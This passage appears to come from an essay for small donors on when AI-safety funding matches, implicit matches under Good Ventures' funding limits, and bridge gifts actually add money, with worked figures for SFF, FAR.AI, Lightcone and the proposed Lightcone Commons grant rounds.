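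In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered two funds $2 for every $1 they raised from other donors. The Long-Term Future Fund claimed its whole match, so a small gift in September probably only claimed matching money that later donors would have claimed. Its sister fund for community building had claimed less than half of its match by December, so each $1,000 from a small donor there brought in another $2,000. But Open Philanthropy would probably have spent that money on other long-term projects, so the match mostly let the donor move money between projects and added little to the total.

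A match can also pay out when it hasn't led anyone to give. SFF counts gifts that donors had already promised before the pledge, and gifts from people who have never heard of the pledge. It also counts foundations' grants, unless the applicant has excluded them. FAR.AI's pledge was for $719,000 at $0.25 per dollar, so FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million from others by 30 September 2026 to receive the full amount. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, funders committed more than ten times that $2.9 million in 2025, though some of the money may have arrived too early to count or come from SFF. If at least a tenth of it was eligible, a $10,000 gift from an individual did not change what Tallinn paid.

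Lightcone Infrastructure needed $2 million by 31 March 2026 to claim $500,000 at the same rate. The $1,458,355 on its main donation page would have brought in about $365,000, if all of it was eligible. Unless Lightcone raised the rest elsewhere, each further $10,000 would have brought another $2,500 from Tallinn, a small bonus but probably a real one. A donor choosing between matches should ask each group how much it has left to claim and what large gifts it expects, and prefer the match that looks likely to fall short. She should still compare the projects, because a match may be falling short for good reason.

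### Matches that nobody announces

When a grantee limits Good Ventures' share of its funding, an outside gift can lead Good Ventures to give more. Open Philanthropy called this an "implicit" match, and also occasionally offered formal $1-for-$1 matches.

The size of an implicit match depends on the grantee's limit. If Good Ventures may supply at most a fraction k of the budget, each outside dollar allows it to add:

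k / (1 − k)

Each extra dollar from other donors lets Good Ventures give $1 more when its limit is 50 percent of a group's funding, and about $0.67 more when the limit is 40 percent. This applies only when the limit is what holds the grant down. Suppose Good Ventures is willing to give a group $600,000, the limit is 50 percent, and other donors have given $500,000. Good Ventures can then give only $500,000, and another $10,000 from other donors would let it give $510,000. If other donors had given $700,000, Good Ventures could already give the full $600,000, so another $10,000 would not increase its grant.

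This kind of match is the most likely to move money that would otherwise have stayed unspent, at least for that year. Coefficient Giving hasn't announced a fixed AI safety budget that it must spend, so money that a group turns down because of its limit can stay in Good Ventures' reserves. Grantmakers might instead use the time they save to make another grant, but one group's limit probably doesn't save them much time.

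The best time for such a gift is shortly before the group tells Coefficient Giving how much it has raised from others. Once a grantmaker has settled a two-year or three-year grant, an outside gift may not bring in more grant money until the renewal. At a group with no limit, reporting the gift to Coefficient Giving can instead reduce the grant, because a grantmaker filling a funding gap may subtract the gift. The donor therefore needs to ask the group about its policy before deciding whether to give early or late.

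### What faster decisions do to bridging gifts

In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka described a faster alternative to SFF's rounds that uses similar software. He planned a round every three months, with applications due two months before recommendations. The first deadline was around 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. Those who applied after the August deadline were to hear around 23 January 2027. Successful applicants should be paid within a month of the decision.

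The table shows how much this shortens the wait for a project with three months of money left. It excludes speculation grants and other emergency money.

| Where and when the project applies | Wait for a decision | Months without money before payment |
|---|---|---|
| SFF, just before the deadline | About 5 months | 2 to 5 |
| SFF, just after the deadline | About 17 months, if next year's dates are the same | 14 or more |
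| Lightcone Commons, just before a deadline | 2 months | None |
| Lightcone Commons, just after a deadline | 5 months | 2 to 3 |

Coefficient Giving can be even faster. One of its grants went through in twelve days, but it was for a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so an unknown researcher shouldn't expect the same. The funder has, however, cut steps from its process for all kinds of grants, especially those clearly above its funding bar.

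When waits for grants are shorter, fewer projects need bridge funding, but the remaining gaps take less money to cover. A $10,000 gift can carry a project through a four-month gap only if the project costs $2,500 a month or less, but it can carry a project that costs $10,000 a month through a one-month gap. A small donor may therefore be able to save a larger project than before, if she can find one that still needs bridge funding.

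Small donors who support projects until the next grant round will have competition from Lightcone Commons, which lets funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, much like SFF's speculation grants. If one of these grantors gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to it in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. The same money could in principle support four projects a year in this way, while a small donor's gift can be spent only once. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but he hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get part of their money within one or two weeks. If this happens, small donors will be most useful to people the grantors don't know or have misjudged.

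The platform also has its own match. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders put in $10 million. Habryka's provisional list already had a little over $14 million from others, including about $5 million from Moskovitz, so a few thousand dollars more would not have affected Tallinn's offer. An individual with $10,000 can't easily take part, because Habryka wants funders who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round, but she could instead give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million.

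Money that joins this way partly replaces other funders' money by design. When two funders want to support the same project, the software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $3 million and the other $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. Without the smaller funder, the larger one would have paid the full $100,000. It can now spend the $25,000 it saved on the next project on its list in the same round. As long as the larger funder doesn't reduce its budget, the field as a whole still receives all of the smaller funder's money.

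The new system does not include SFF's special treatment of matching pledges. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons decide for themselves whether a match makes a grant more cost-effective. This should help small donors a little, since evaluators can ignore a match that other gifts would have filled anyway, and groups will have less reason to advertise matches.

Suppose a donor has $10,000 in December 2026. If a project has applied to Lightcone Commons and can pay its staff until March, she can wait six weeks, until about 23 January, to see what it receives and then fill part of any remaining gap. If the project can't pay its staff in January, she should give in December, even though the round may make her gift look unnecessary a few weeks later.
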